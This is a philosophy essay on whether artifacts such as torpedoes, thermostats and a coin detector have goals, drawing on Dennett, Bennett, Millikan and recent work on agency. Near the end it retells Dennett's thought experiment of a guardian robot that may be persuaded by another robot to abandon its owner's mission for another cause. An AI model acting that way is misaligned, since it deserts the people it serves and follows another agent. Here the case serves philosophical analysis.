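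Field theory and cybernetics agree on how a torpedo works. A cybernetic diagram would show a loop from the microphone to the controller, then to the rudder, and back to the microphone. The last link runs through the water, since turning the rudder changes what the microphone picks up only because there is sound for the torpedo to move through. Field theorists think this link deserves more attention than it usually gets.

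They have a point, because the torpedo responds directly to the sound that reaches it and only indirectly to the ship. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so noise from a ship 3 kilometres away takes two seconds to arrive. A ship moving at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time. If the ship vanished, the torpedo would behave for two seconds as if the ship were still there.

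But the sound field doesn't determine the goal by itself. Suppose a technician swaps two wires so that the torpedo turns away from the louder side. It now steers away from ships as reliably as it used to steer toward them. The sound field hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the wiring.

Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They argue that there may be two goal-directed systems here, with light guiding the organism's movement and something larger than the gene guiding the switch. For the torpedo, the larger thing would presumably be the technician's intentions, which they also regard as a kind of field. This reply is consistent, but it means accepting that the sound guides the torpedo only after something else has determined how the torpedo will respond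 to it. Field theory therefore explains how the torpedo finds the ship better than it explains why the ship is its goal. Babcock and McShea offer what they take to be a regularity among goal-directed things, not a definition of goal-directedness.

Even as a regularity, their statement that "guidance always comes from the outside" looks too strong for artifacts, because some can recover from disturbances without an outside signal. Long before torpedoes could home on sound, they used gyroscopes to hold a straight course. If a wave turns such a torpedo, the gyroscope keeps its orientation and the rudder brings the torpedo back to its heading. A missile with inertial navigation can go further by measuring its own accelerations, calculating how far it has drifted and correcting for this. But it needs to have its starting point and its target's position in advance, its errors build up over time,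 and without an outside signal it can't follow a ship that changes course unpredictably.

### A silent ship and a decoy

Suppose the ship's captain hears the torpedo coming and stops the engines. The ship is still there and the torpedo still works, but the sound field is gone. Under the 1943 scheme, the torpedo's behaviour is no longer teleological, because no signals from the goal are controlling it. Field theory also implies that nothing is directing it towards the ship.

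Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, discuss a bacterium in much the same position. The bacterium alternates straight runs with random tumbles. In a food gradient, its runs are longer when the concentration is higher, so on average it moves towards the food. Without a gradient, it still runs and tumbles but with no overall pattern. Babcock and McShea conclude that the bacterium has *more* agency outside the gradient, because they measure agency by how far a thing's own internal structure controls it. They don't think more agency is always better, and note that a bacterium that stays away from food will starve. If their reasoning extends to torpedoes, stopping the target's engines gives the torpedo more control over itself, even though it loses its direction.

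This is hardest to accept for a torpedo that, when it loses the sound, searches in widening circles until it detects engines again. No field guides it towards the ship while it circles, so according to field theory the circling isn't directed towards the ship. Yet an observer who thinks the torpedo is still looking for the ship will correctly predict that it will turn if the engines restart. Field theorists could reply that this prediction only describes what the torpedo is disposed to do, and that its goal-directed behaviour resumes when the sound does. The disagreement is then partly about whether goals belong to devices or to stretches of behaviour. People speak as though they belong to devices, since nobody would say that the torpedo acquired a new goal each time the captain restarted the engines.

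A decoy raises a different problem. Suppose the ship drops a device that makes the same noise as the ship, but louder, and the torpedo turns towards it. If a current pushes the torpedo aside, it steers back towards the decoy. According to field theory, the decoy's sound now directs the torpedo, just as the ship's sound did before. The 1943 definition gives the same result, because the controlling signals come from the decoy and the final condition is contact with it. Neither account explains why we want to say that the decoy *fooled* the torpedo.

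Babcock and McShea could look for the failure in a larger system. They argue that a hammer has its function only as part of a system that includes someone's intentions. In the same way, the torpedo is part of a navy's plan to sink a ship, and the decoy has frustrated that plan. But then "the torpedo missed its target" is about the designer's purpose, and the torpedo itself has not failed at anything.

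It is also unclear whether the decoy changed the torpedo's goal. If the goal is whatever is making the noise that steers the torpedo, it changed from the ship to the decoy. If the goal is to reach the loudest source of engine noise, it stayed the same and the torpedo succeeded. If the goal is to hit the ship, it also stayed the same, but the torpedo failed. The torpedo follows the same path under all three descriptions, so observing the path can't show which one is right.

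Suppose the torpedo can also detect echoes from a large steel hull, and the decoy doesn't produce any. We have more reason to say that a torpedo is after ships if it turns away from the decoy when it finds no hull than if it carries on regardless. A better decoy might fool it too. But each additional check brings the range of things the torpedo will pursue closer to what its designers wanted it to hit, and leaves less reason to describe its goal as mere noise.

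### Living things and the artifact model

Babcock and McShea apply the same account to organisms. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves, while artifacts get their ends from a craftsman outside them. Babcock and McShea call this view of artifacts the artifact model, and argue that a version of it fits everything that is goal-directed. A young sunflower, for example, turns to follow the sun. Like a torpedo, it needs its internal parts to turn, in this case genes and tissues, but they don't determine which way it turns. In a greenhouse with a fixed light, sunflowers stop their daily movement from east to west.

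*Living systems are targeted* (García-Valdecasas, 2025, *Biology and Philosophy*) objects that the artifact model doesn't suit living things and makes too many physical processes teleological. The paper distinguishes "terminal" processes, which follow the general thermodynamic tendency towards disorder and end in increased entropy, from "targeted" processes, which use that tendency to stay away from equilibrium, as an organism does when it uses energy to maintain its own organisation. García-Valdecasas argues that living systems generate their own sources of guidance and are directed towards themselves as well as towards external fields.

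The target-seeking torpedo is not targeted in this sense, because its homing does nothing to maintain it. It doesn't fit the category of terminal process very well either, since it can burn fuel to move against a current. The objection therefore applies mainly to treating organisms as if they were torpedoes, and does little to weaken field theory as an account of how torpedoes home. García-Valdecasas has made a related complaint against theories that explain goals by an organism's internal organisation. One of these theories is autopoiesis, which holds that living things are systems that produce themselves. García-Valdecasas (2021) argued that some non-living processes meet its criteria without being teleological, such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces its own catalyst.

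Field theorists have a good answer to the point about self-generated guidance. McShea and Babcock explain that a guiding field has to be outside the thing it guides, but not necessarily outside the organism. In a developing embryo, cells secrete chemicals that form large gradients, and these gradients guide the cells. The gradients are outside each cell but inside the embryo, so an organism can produce its own guidance without contradicting the theory.

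Babcock and McShea use the same idea to distinguish things that a field merely carries along from things that contribute more to their own movement. They describe two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current is dragging one of them out, while the other wants to escape the noise of some children. Both are goal-directed on their view, but the second shows more agency because that swimmer's movement depends on internal wants and motor systems. A torpedo would presumably fall between the two swimmers, as it has internal controls but far fewer than a person.

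McShea and Babcock also accept that their theory covers a great deal, including a ball in a bowl, but say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A ball has no relevant structure inside it, whereas a dung beetle has many levels of structure and many systems working in parallel. They think this is an advantage, because it allows for intermediate cases between non-living and living things. A hurricane, for example, forms its own eye and eye wall, which help maintain the storm. They also challenge anyone who restricts goals to living things to explain why goals would have appeared exactly when life did.

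These replies address where guidance comes from better than they address whom or what it benefits. If degrees of goal-directedness depend on how many levels and parallel systems a thing has, a sufficiently elaborate torpedo could count as more goal-directed than a bacterium. García-Valdecasas would presumably reject that result, because only the bacterium is keeping itself alive. Some torpedoes even help to generate their own guidance by sending out pulses of sound and steering by the echoes, but they blow themselves up when they succeed.

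## The thermostat

A thermostat controls the temperature of a room by negative feedback, much as a torpedo controls its heading. There is always some air for it to measure, so the problem of a torpedo whose target ship is missing hardly arises. It is also simple enough to understand in a few minutes, which makes it a good test of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. If saying that a device wants something adds nothing once we understand its mechanism, that should be easiest to see in a thermostat.

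### Three ways to predict it

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer finds out what the system is made of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the materials and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

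Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. An engineer taking the physical stance would calculate how far the metal strip bends at 17 degrees, find that it closes a contact, and follow the current to the boiler. A householder taking the design stance only needs to know that thermostats turn the boiler on when a room is colder than the setting. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that and that the boiler will warm it. All three people would predict that the boiler will start.

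Predictions from the three stances can differ when something unusual happens. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the strip warms up and the boiler stops while the room is still cold. From the intentional stance, we can explain this by attributing to the thermostat a false belief that the room is warm. Dennett allows for false beliefs but says that each one needs a special story, which in this case is the candle. If the contacts have corroded, however, the boiler won't start at any temperature. We can predict this only from the physical stance, because in the other two we assume that the device works.

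Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, "going along with the gag". It can believe, among other things, that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that it should start the boiler if it wants the room warmer. He doesn't list the desires, though wanting the room warmer is clearly one of them. He then takes most of this back because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The most we can say is that it believes some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K.

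### The same unit in a tank or a train

Dennett replaces the words with letters because the same control mechanism could do other jobs. Such a unit might compare an incoming signal with a set level and close a switch when the signal is too low. With a temperature sensor and a boiler attached, it regulates the temperature of a room. With a float and a pump, it could regulate the amount of water in a tank, and with a speedometer and an engine, the speed of a train. The inside of the unit is the same in all three cases, so nothing inside it can make its states about temperature. According to Dennett, the thermostat's belief is about this particular boiler only because someone has fastened it to this boiler.

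Whether this artifact's goal changed with its surroundings depends on where we draw the line around the artifact. If the artifact is the control unit, its goal changed from a warm room to a full tank when somebody moved a few wires outside it. If the artifact includes the sensor and the boiler, that person took one artifact apart and built another, rather than changing its surroundings. We could also say that the unit had the same goal all along, which was to keep its input at the set level. This description is true in the room, the tank and the train, but it is less useful than the others because we can use it to predict when the switch will close but not whether the pipes will freeze.

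The unit's goal depends on both the unit and what it controls, because the unit can only regulate something that responds to its switch in the right direction. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner instead of a boiler. When the room is too cold, the switch closes, the air conditioner starts and the room gets colder, so the switch stays closed. The unit is working exactly as before, but it now drives the room away from 20 degrees.

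Dennett thinks such substitutions get harder as a device acquires more senses and more tasks. They are easy for the simple thermostat, which is why he thinks its states have so little meaning.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour, they may be too easy to have. Dennett considers the lectern in the room where he is lecturing. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

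Dennett replies that we gain no predictive power by attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. If it had been on wheels on a sloping floor, we could just as easily have said that it wanted to reach the wall. Attributing a desire to a thermostat does help with prediction, since someone who knows only that it "wants" 20 degrees can predict how the room will recover from a cold night.

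The lectern illustrates a general problem, which McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) state mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by its policy, the rule by which it turns what it senses into what it does. To interpret the system as having beliefs and a goal, an observer imagines an environment and adds a success signal, which the system may be unable to detect. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if the observer imagines an environment where success is impossible, no policy does better than any other, so the interpretation is permissible for every system.

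McGregor and colleagues also prove that an interpretation of this kind can pick out a policy uniquely only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. But a lectern that always stays put is as deterministic as a thermostat, so determinism doesn't distinguish the two. Their framework fits well with the rewiring argument, because interpreting a system means attributing a goal and an environment to it together, and the environment need not be the real one. The same control unit could be optimal both for an imagined room and for an imagined tank. They consider it a strength of their approach that one system can have several interpretations.

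We need a criterion besides optimality to exclude the lectern, and simplicity is one candidate. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares how simply we can describe a thing as an agent and as a device. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newtonian physics gives the simpler account. A trained network that plays the board game Go is much simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is very short, whereas a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

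The thermostat is on the "knife edge" between a device and an agent. We can describe it as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that makes sure the temperature is close to the setting, and these descriptions are about equally simple. On this test, the lectern is plainly a device, since "it stays where it is" is much shorter than any story about it wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world.

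### Martians and engineers

Another objection to the appeal to predictive gain is that the gain varies from person to person. An engineer who understands the thermostat gains nothing from treating it as an agent, while someone with no mechanical aptitude may find this helpful. It would be very odd if whether the thermostat had beliefs depended on how well the observer understood it.

Dennett's earlier work encouraged this reading. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) quotes an early passage in which he treats the success of the stance as a pragmatic matter, whether or not the object "really" has beliefs and desires. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage the reading. He now said that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work if they did is a perfectly objective fact.

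The philosopher Robert Nozick had pressed the objection by imagining beings of vastly superior intelligence. Dennett makes them Martians, who are to us as engineers are to thermostats. They can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. If being a believer depends on whether the stance is useful, apparently we are not believers from their point of view.

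Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and can predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. Countless other movements would also have placed that order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a pattern, however good their predictions are.

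Dennett adds a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house. To a Martian without the idea of belief, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

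*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test for whether such a pattern is real. Dennett uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form black squares with a few errors, describing the squares and then listing the errors takes fewer bits. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can think of it.

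A thermostat passes this test easily. Suppose someone records whether the boiler is on every minute for a week, making 10,080 entries. Anyone who knows the room temperatures and the boiler's state at the start can work out every entry from one rule: the boiler starts when the room falls to 19 degrees and stops when it reaches 21. A Martian who thought only about particles would miss this pattern, and would also miss that an electronic sensor in place of the metal strip could have produced the same record.

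But the engineer hasn't missed anything, having already described the rule about 19 and 21 degrees without mentioning wanting. Dennett's reply to Nozick works for stockbrokers because, he says, only the intentional stance can describe the patterns in what they do. He makes no such claim for thermostats, and he accepts that it is easy to discover how a simple one works. So his reply works against a physicist who sees only particles, but not against an engineer who also understands designs.

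Dennett can still say that the thermostat's status doesn't vary from one observer to another, since the stance would work for the engineer too. This answers the charge of relativity, but it doesn't show that we have much reason to attribute beliefs or desires to the thermostat. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. A thermostat's behaviour is reliably predictable but not voluminously so, because its switch has only two positions. He calls the thermostat a degenerate case, but insists that there is no "magic moment" on the way from thermostats to people.

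### One goal, many mechanisms

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett broadly sided with Dennett but wanted a firmer rule. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* considers a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 Celsius). We can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68. We can also say that its switch closes whenever the switch's temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70, and explain this without mentioning 68 as a goal. This single mechanical account covers everything the goal was supposed to explain. Bennett argues that in such cases we should accept the mechanical account and that the goal-based one is false.

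In his view, talk of goals is legitimate only if it meets the *unity condition*. We must be able to explain a range of behaviour by saying that the system did each thing because it thought this was the way to achieve a certain goal, and no single mechanical generalisation may cover the same range. An animal looking for food meets this condition. It may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to many different smells, sights and sounds. Any mechanism these episodes share is probably also involved in behaviour unrelated to food. They belong together because each time the animal had evidence that it could get food by doing something, and did it. Grouping them this way lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, even if we can't say how.

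A thermostat lacks this variety. It copes with varied disturbances, such as open windows, frosty nights and rooms full of guests, but each one affects it only by changing the temperature of its strip, and its only response is to open or close a switch. A device can therefore show both persistence and plasticity and still fail Bennett's condition. A torpedo that steers only by sound presumably fails for the same reason. One that also checks for a steel hull does slightly better, because it uses two kinds of evidence about the same target.

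Describing thermostats in terms of goals does capture what they have in common. Some contain a metal strip and others an electronic sensor, but they all keep a room near a setting. However, Bennett's condition is about the behaviour of a single system, and the differences between thermostats don't make this one's behaviour more varied.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, intuition doesn't give Peacocke much support. He thinks that if we found that a simple link between a fly's position and the movement of a chameleon's tongue explained how the chameleon catches flies, a natural response would be "Oh, so that's all it was!" In answer to Donald Davidson, Bennett says the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism,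 not on whether we know about it.

Dennett (1993) raises a more basic objection in his reply to Bennett, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He says that what one theorist treats as a unifying concept, another can treat as shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic responses. A patient enough biologist could list every stimulus that sets the animal hunting and every movement that follows without mentioning food as a goal. But the list would not tell us what the animal will do in situations it leaves out. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that evolution and learning both give us reason to expect the animal to have ways of getting food that we haven't seen. Dennett agrees, and allows that the same could be true of an artifact.

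The thermostat's list has two entries, and there is no reason to expect a third. If the boiler breaks down on a cold night, the thermostat won't close the curtains. This limitation seems to me to explain what the thermostat lacks better than the fact that engineers understand it, because the limitation would remain even if nobody understood the device. Bennett has no objection to artifacts as such. He grants that thermostats show the bare structure of goal talk, in which a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that A is the way to get it.

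But he goes too far in calling the goal account false. The rule about 66 and 70 degrees makes it unnecessary to mention a goal of 68, but the goal account can still be true. If having a goal only means correcting disturbances, as the cybernetic view holds, then the mechanical account explains *how* the thermostat has one.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that before we can say whether a thermostat is an agent, we have to choose which system we are talking about and what would count as its having a goal. Dennett and Bennett both assume that we already know these things. Abel and colleagues work in reinforcement learning, which studies how systems learn to act so as to earn a reward. Drawing on earlier definitions, they define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what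 it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may or may not count as part of the person using it. The source of an action depends on which causes we include in our model of the situation. Any behaviour fits some goal, because a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with whatever a system does. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

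For a thermostat, the choices might go like this:

| Choice | A frame that favours agency | A frame that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The thermostat, with its sensor and switch | The metal strip alone |
| Source of action | The switch starts the boiler | The householder starts it, by choosing the setting |
| Goal | Any end state that the device restores | Only a goal that we need in order to explain what it does |
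| Adaptation | Switching on when the room cools | Learning a better rule for switching on |

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the rest, since moving it changes which thing we are asking about. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone. But the choice about adaptation may be less deep than it looks. In every frame, a thermostat responds to changes in temperature and doesn't change its own rule, but frames differ in which of these facts we use to judge whether it adapts.

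To show how easily we can attribute goals, Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We can describe it as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. But a thermostat could be broken in this way for two reasons. Its dial may have jammed at 20, so that it still regulates the room but the householder can't change the target. Or its switch may have jammed, so that the boiler runs constantly and happens to keep the room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room is at 20 in both cases. If the temperature outside falls to −5, the thermostat with the jammed dial brings its room back to 20, while the room with the jammed switch cools to 10.

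Someone who sees only the first day can attribute the same goal to both devices, and nothing they have seen will prove them wrong. But the difference on the second day doesn't depend on anyone's frame. There is still good reason to attribute a goal of its own to the thermostat with the jammed dial, even though it doesn't give its owner the right temperature. There is hardly any reason to attribute one to the thermostat with the jammed switch, even though it gave the owner exactly the right temperature for one day.

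Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", but a choice can be made for good reasons. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, though whether the train hits the buffers does not, and someone on the platform has good reason to measure the speed relative to the platform. Similarly, a householder worried about frozen pipes has good reason to prefer a frame in which recovering from cold weather counts. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also makes agency relative to a theory at a chosen scale. But within that theory, it is a causal question whether changing what the agent does at its boundary would change what is likely to happen outside.

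Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. If it can, their view becomes quite close to Dennett's, and "arbitrary" is too strong a word. Some cases would still be undecided, probably including the thermostat if describing it as a device is as simple as describing it as an agent.

### A delegated system

Other recent work treats the question as having a definite answer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets out a taxonomy of agents, intended mainly for AI assistants that act on someone's behalf, and concludes that a thermostat isn't an agent. On this taxonomy, an agent must have at least some degree of five things: standing intentions, perception of its situation, an appraisal of what matters in it, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. A thermostat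 doesn't qualify because it has no appraisal.

Ferreira sets two conditions for appraisal. The system must apply something it has stored, such as a memory or a model of its surroundings, to what it senses now. It must also weigh *how much* the situation matters instead of using a fixed test. The thermostat stores its setting but only compares the temperature with it, switching "always and immediately" when the temperature crosses that setting. It gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching, but the outcome never changes how it behaves next time.

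The taxonomy instead classes the thermostat as a "delegated system". The person who turns the dial gives the device its task and can change or cancel it, which for Ferreira makes the setting a minimal mandate. In older terms, the thermostat's aim is derived from its user. That seems to explain why the setting is 20 degrees rather than 18, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat, once set, has a goal of its own. The thermostat with the jammed dial keeps restoring 20 degrees after its owner has cancelled the task.

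*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a similar reason: a thermostat "merely reacts" and has no internal workings that would let it evaluate alternative possibilities. A thermostat does indeed never consider leaving the boiler off, but the Go-playing network in *Agents and Devices* can also be entirely reactive. It can choose each move without searching through what might follow and still play at a high level, and its next move is much easier to predict if we assume that it is trying to win. If merely reacting rules out having a goal, the network has no goal either. If it only rules out being an agent in some richer sense, the thermostat could still have the goal of a warm room.

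## A coin detector moved to another country, and a robot built to protect its owner

Unlike a thermostat, which shows its target temperature on a dial, the coin detector in a vending machine has no visible sign of what it is supposed to detect. To find out, we have to ask who is using it and where. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, starts from such a detector and concludes that human minds get their purposes in much the same way as machines do.

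Bennett complained that a vending machine is an even worse example of a thing with beliefs and desires than a thermostat. Dennett agreed, and said he had deliberately chosen a device so simple that nobody would argue about what to say about it. The detector doesn't pursue anything, so it can't show persistence or plasticity. It is useful for asking what makes a device's response a mistake, a question that also came up when a decoy drew the torpedo away from the ship.

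### Quarters in Panama

Dennett calls his device a *two-bitser*, after "two bits", American slang for 25 cents. When someone puts a US quarter in the slot, the device goes into a state he labels Q and accepts the coin. Like any detector, it makes mistakes. It sometimes rejects genuine quarters, and certain worthless discs, which Dennett calls objects of kind K, put it into state Q as reliably as quarters do.

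Suppose someone ships the device to Panama and installs it in a soft-drink machine. The local quarter-balboa has the same value, weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter, but a different design and lettering. A coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. The device therefore responds to every coin and disc exactly as before, but the set of responses that count as mistakes has changed.

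| What goes into the slot | What the device does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Error | Correct |
| Disc of kind K | Accepts it | Error | Error |

US money is also legal tender in Panama, so a real owner there might not mind an occasional US quarter. The table is based on Dennett's assumption that the owner wants only quarter-balboas.

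The physics of the device doesn't determine which column to use. We could say that Q means "a disc of roughly this weight and size", and then all three acceptances would be correct in both countries. Why should Q mean "quarter" and not "quarter or quarter-balboa or disc of kind K"? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Dennett's answer for the two-bitser is that the people who design, own and use it intend it to detect quarters.

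Talking about errors still helps us make predictions. If discs of kind K became common, we could expect owners to pay for better sensors and forgers to respond with better discs. We could expect the same if quarter-balboas became common in Chicago, but in Panama City a large number of them would only mean that the machine was selling a lot of drinks. Someone who knew how the sensor worked but nothing about its owners could not predict this difference.

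### When the new job begins

Suppose the device has accepted quarters for ten years, and its first coin in Panama is a quarter-balboa. Dennett asks whether it has correctly detected a quarter-balboa or, from force of habit, mistaken one for a quarter. Nothing inside the device distinguishes it from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially. Dennett then imagines adding a counter that stands at 1,435,792 when the device leaves the United States and that nobody resets. The counter gives the device a record of its past, but it is hard to see why that should settle the matter.

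Dennett agrees with Millikan, whose "proper functions" depend on history, that the device's function depends on what it was selected for. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function, and its first acceptance of one is correct whatever the counter reads. An artifact can therefore acquire a new purpose without any change to its parts, but it has to be selected for the new job as well as moved.

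We can test this answer on two identical machines that arrive on the same ship. The franchise-holder ordered one, while the other was loaded by mistake, and a dock worker plugs it in without thinking about it. Each then accepts a quarter-balboa. According to Dennett, the ordered machine's acceptance is correct. The stray machine's first acceptance "would mean nothing", but once somebody notices that the machine is useful and keeps it for that reason, its later acceptances count as correct.

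It isn't obvious why the stray machine's first acceptance means nothing rather than counting as an error. The American makers selected the device to detect quarters, and nobody has yet selected it for anything else. If a tourist had brought the same quarter-balboa to Chicago and the same device had accepted it there, Dennett would call that a mistake. The device has the same history of selection in both places, so a strictly historical account would seem to imply that it is wrong in both until someone selects it for something else. Dennett could reply that the makers only meant it to work where people spend quarters. But then its original purpose included a particular environment, and we may not be able to say how far that environment extended, since the makers probably never considered whether it included an American army base in Panama.

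The new function may not have a definite starting date either. Suppose nobody ever thinks about the stray machine, but a technician removes every machine that loses money, and this one stays because it takes in quarter-balboas. The machine is then still there because it detects quarter-balboas, which seems to be enough for a selection account even though no one chose it for that purpose. It would be arbitrary to say that it acquired the function on the technician's second visit rather than the third.

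Selection does help explain why some uses of an object give it a new function and others don't. *Screwdriver Philosophy* (Kroes 2003) discusses the philosopher John Searle's remark that a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver. Searle holds that people assign functions to objects, and that an object is a real screwdriver if its physical features enable it to work as one. Kroes objects that a coin also has the features needed to turn the screw. We could exclude the coin by appealing to its designers' intentions, but Kroes asks why those should count for more than users' intentions. The selection account doesn't have to favour designers. Turning screws isn't why coins are in circulation, whereas the franchise-holder's machine is in Panama because it accepts quarter-balboas.

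But Dennett doesn't treat the franchise-holder's choice as final. The franchise-holder may be a fool, and the choice is one more event in the device's history that needs interpreting. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that happens to be a superb paperweight. Dennett thinks we attribute function more reliably if we look at what a thing is good at and ignore what people say about it.

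This moves him some distance from Millikan's view, and it doesn't fit his own example very well. In both countries, the two-bitser is good at sorting discs by weight, size and metal. To conclude that it is a quarter-balboa detector in Panama, we also need to know which coins people spend there and what the owner gains by accepting them.

### Whose purposes are they?

In 1985 Dennett suggested to Jerry Fodor and some other philosophers that they discuss a vending machine that accepts a slug, as a simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality.

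Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something, as a belief can be about a horse or a desire directed at a drink. An encyclopedia has *derived* intentionality, because its entries are about whales and volcanoes only through the people who write and read them. An encyclopedia put into a computer that answers typed questions is still a tool, and its goal of answering correctly comes from us. Many people feel the same about a chess computer, even though it has states that represent the board and we naturally say it is trying to win. Searle, Fodor and the philosopher Fred Dretske contrast derived intentionality with *original* intentionality, which human minds have without getting it from anyone else.

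On this view, there is no deeper fact about the two-bitser to discover. Saying that it "mistook" a coin is a convenient way to talk about what its owner wanted. The device responds to discs, and the people around it supply the standard that makes a response right or wrong. Its surroundings are decisive because new owners with different purposes would bring a different standard.

Dennett's opponents think human beings are different from the coin detector. Dennett imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" where Earth has horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell the two animals apart. Jones sees a schmorse and thinks "horse". According to the opponents, he either falsely believes that he sees a horse or truly believes that he sees a schmorse, or perhaps the move has confused him so badly that he believes neither. They hold that what he believes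 is a fact about him, which the planet's inhabitants can't change by finding a new use for him.

Some of these philosophers do think that surroundings help determine what a person believes. Tyler Burge argued that someone's mental states could have different contents in a different environment, even if everything inside the person's body were the same. But Burge still assumed that those contents are definite. The dispute is therefore more about whether there is always a correct answer about what a person believes, given all the facts about the person and the environment, than about whether the environment matters to human thought.

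Dennett sees no reason to expect one, and applies the same rules to Jones as to the two-bitser. He asks his opponents which feature of the human case justifies different rules. Greater complexity doesn't seem to be enough, because they also deny original intentionality to very complicated artifacts. Dennett imagines designing one to see what follows from their view.

### Asleep until 2401

Suppose you want to experience life in the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. Your children and grandchildren will be dead for most of that time, and you can't rely on more distant descendants to care about you.

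You could put the capsule in a fixed installation, in the best place you can find, but it couldn't escape if somebody decided to build a motorway there. Or you could put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. Dennett compares the two strategies to those of plants and animals.

Since you will be unconscious, the robot will have to make its own plans. It will need to recognise sources of energy that you couldn't have listed in advance, and to anticipate threats. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, and work out when to cooperate with those robots. You can give it the ultimate goal of keeping you alive, but it will have to derive other goals from its circumstances. Some of these may become projects that last a century.

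Some of the projects may also be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for another cause, or your robot might do something suicidal. Your purpose for the robot hasn't changed, since you are asleep, but anyone who still expects it to protect you will make bad predictions. It has made a mistake by your standard, though it may be doing very well by the standard of the cause it now serves. The device in Panama, by contrast, acquired a new purpose and behaved as before.

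The two-bitser had no such second standard. Suppose that in 2200 a museum acquires the robot, before any other robot has led it astray, and puts it on display. By the selection account, its function is now to be an exhibit. But when its energy runs low or the roof starts to leak onto the capsule, it will still try to leave. We can infer very little about what the robot will do from what the museum chose it for, so a selection account of its purpose seems to leave out the robot's own goal.

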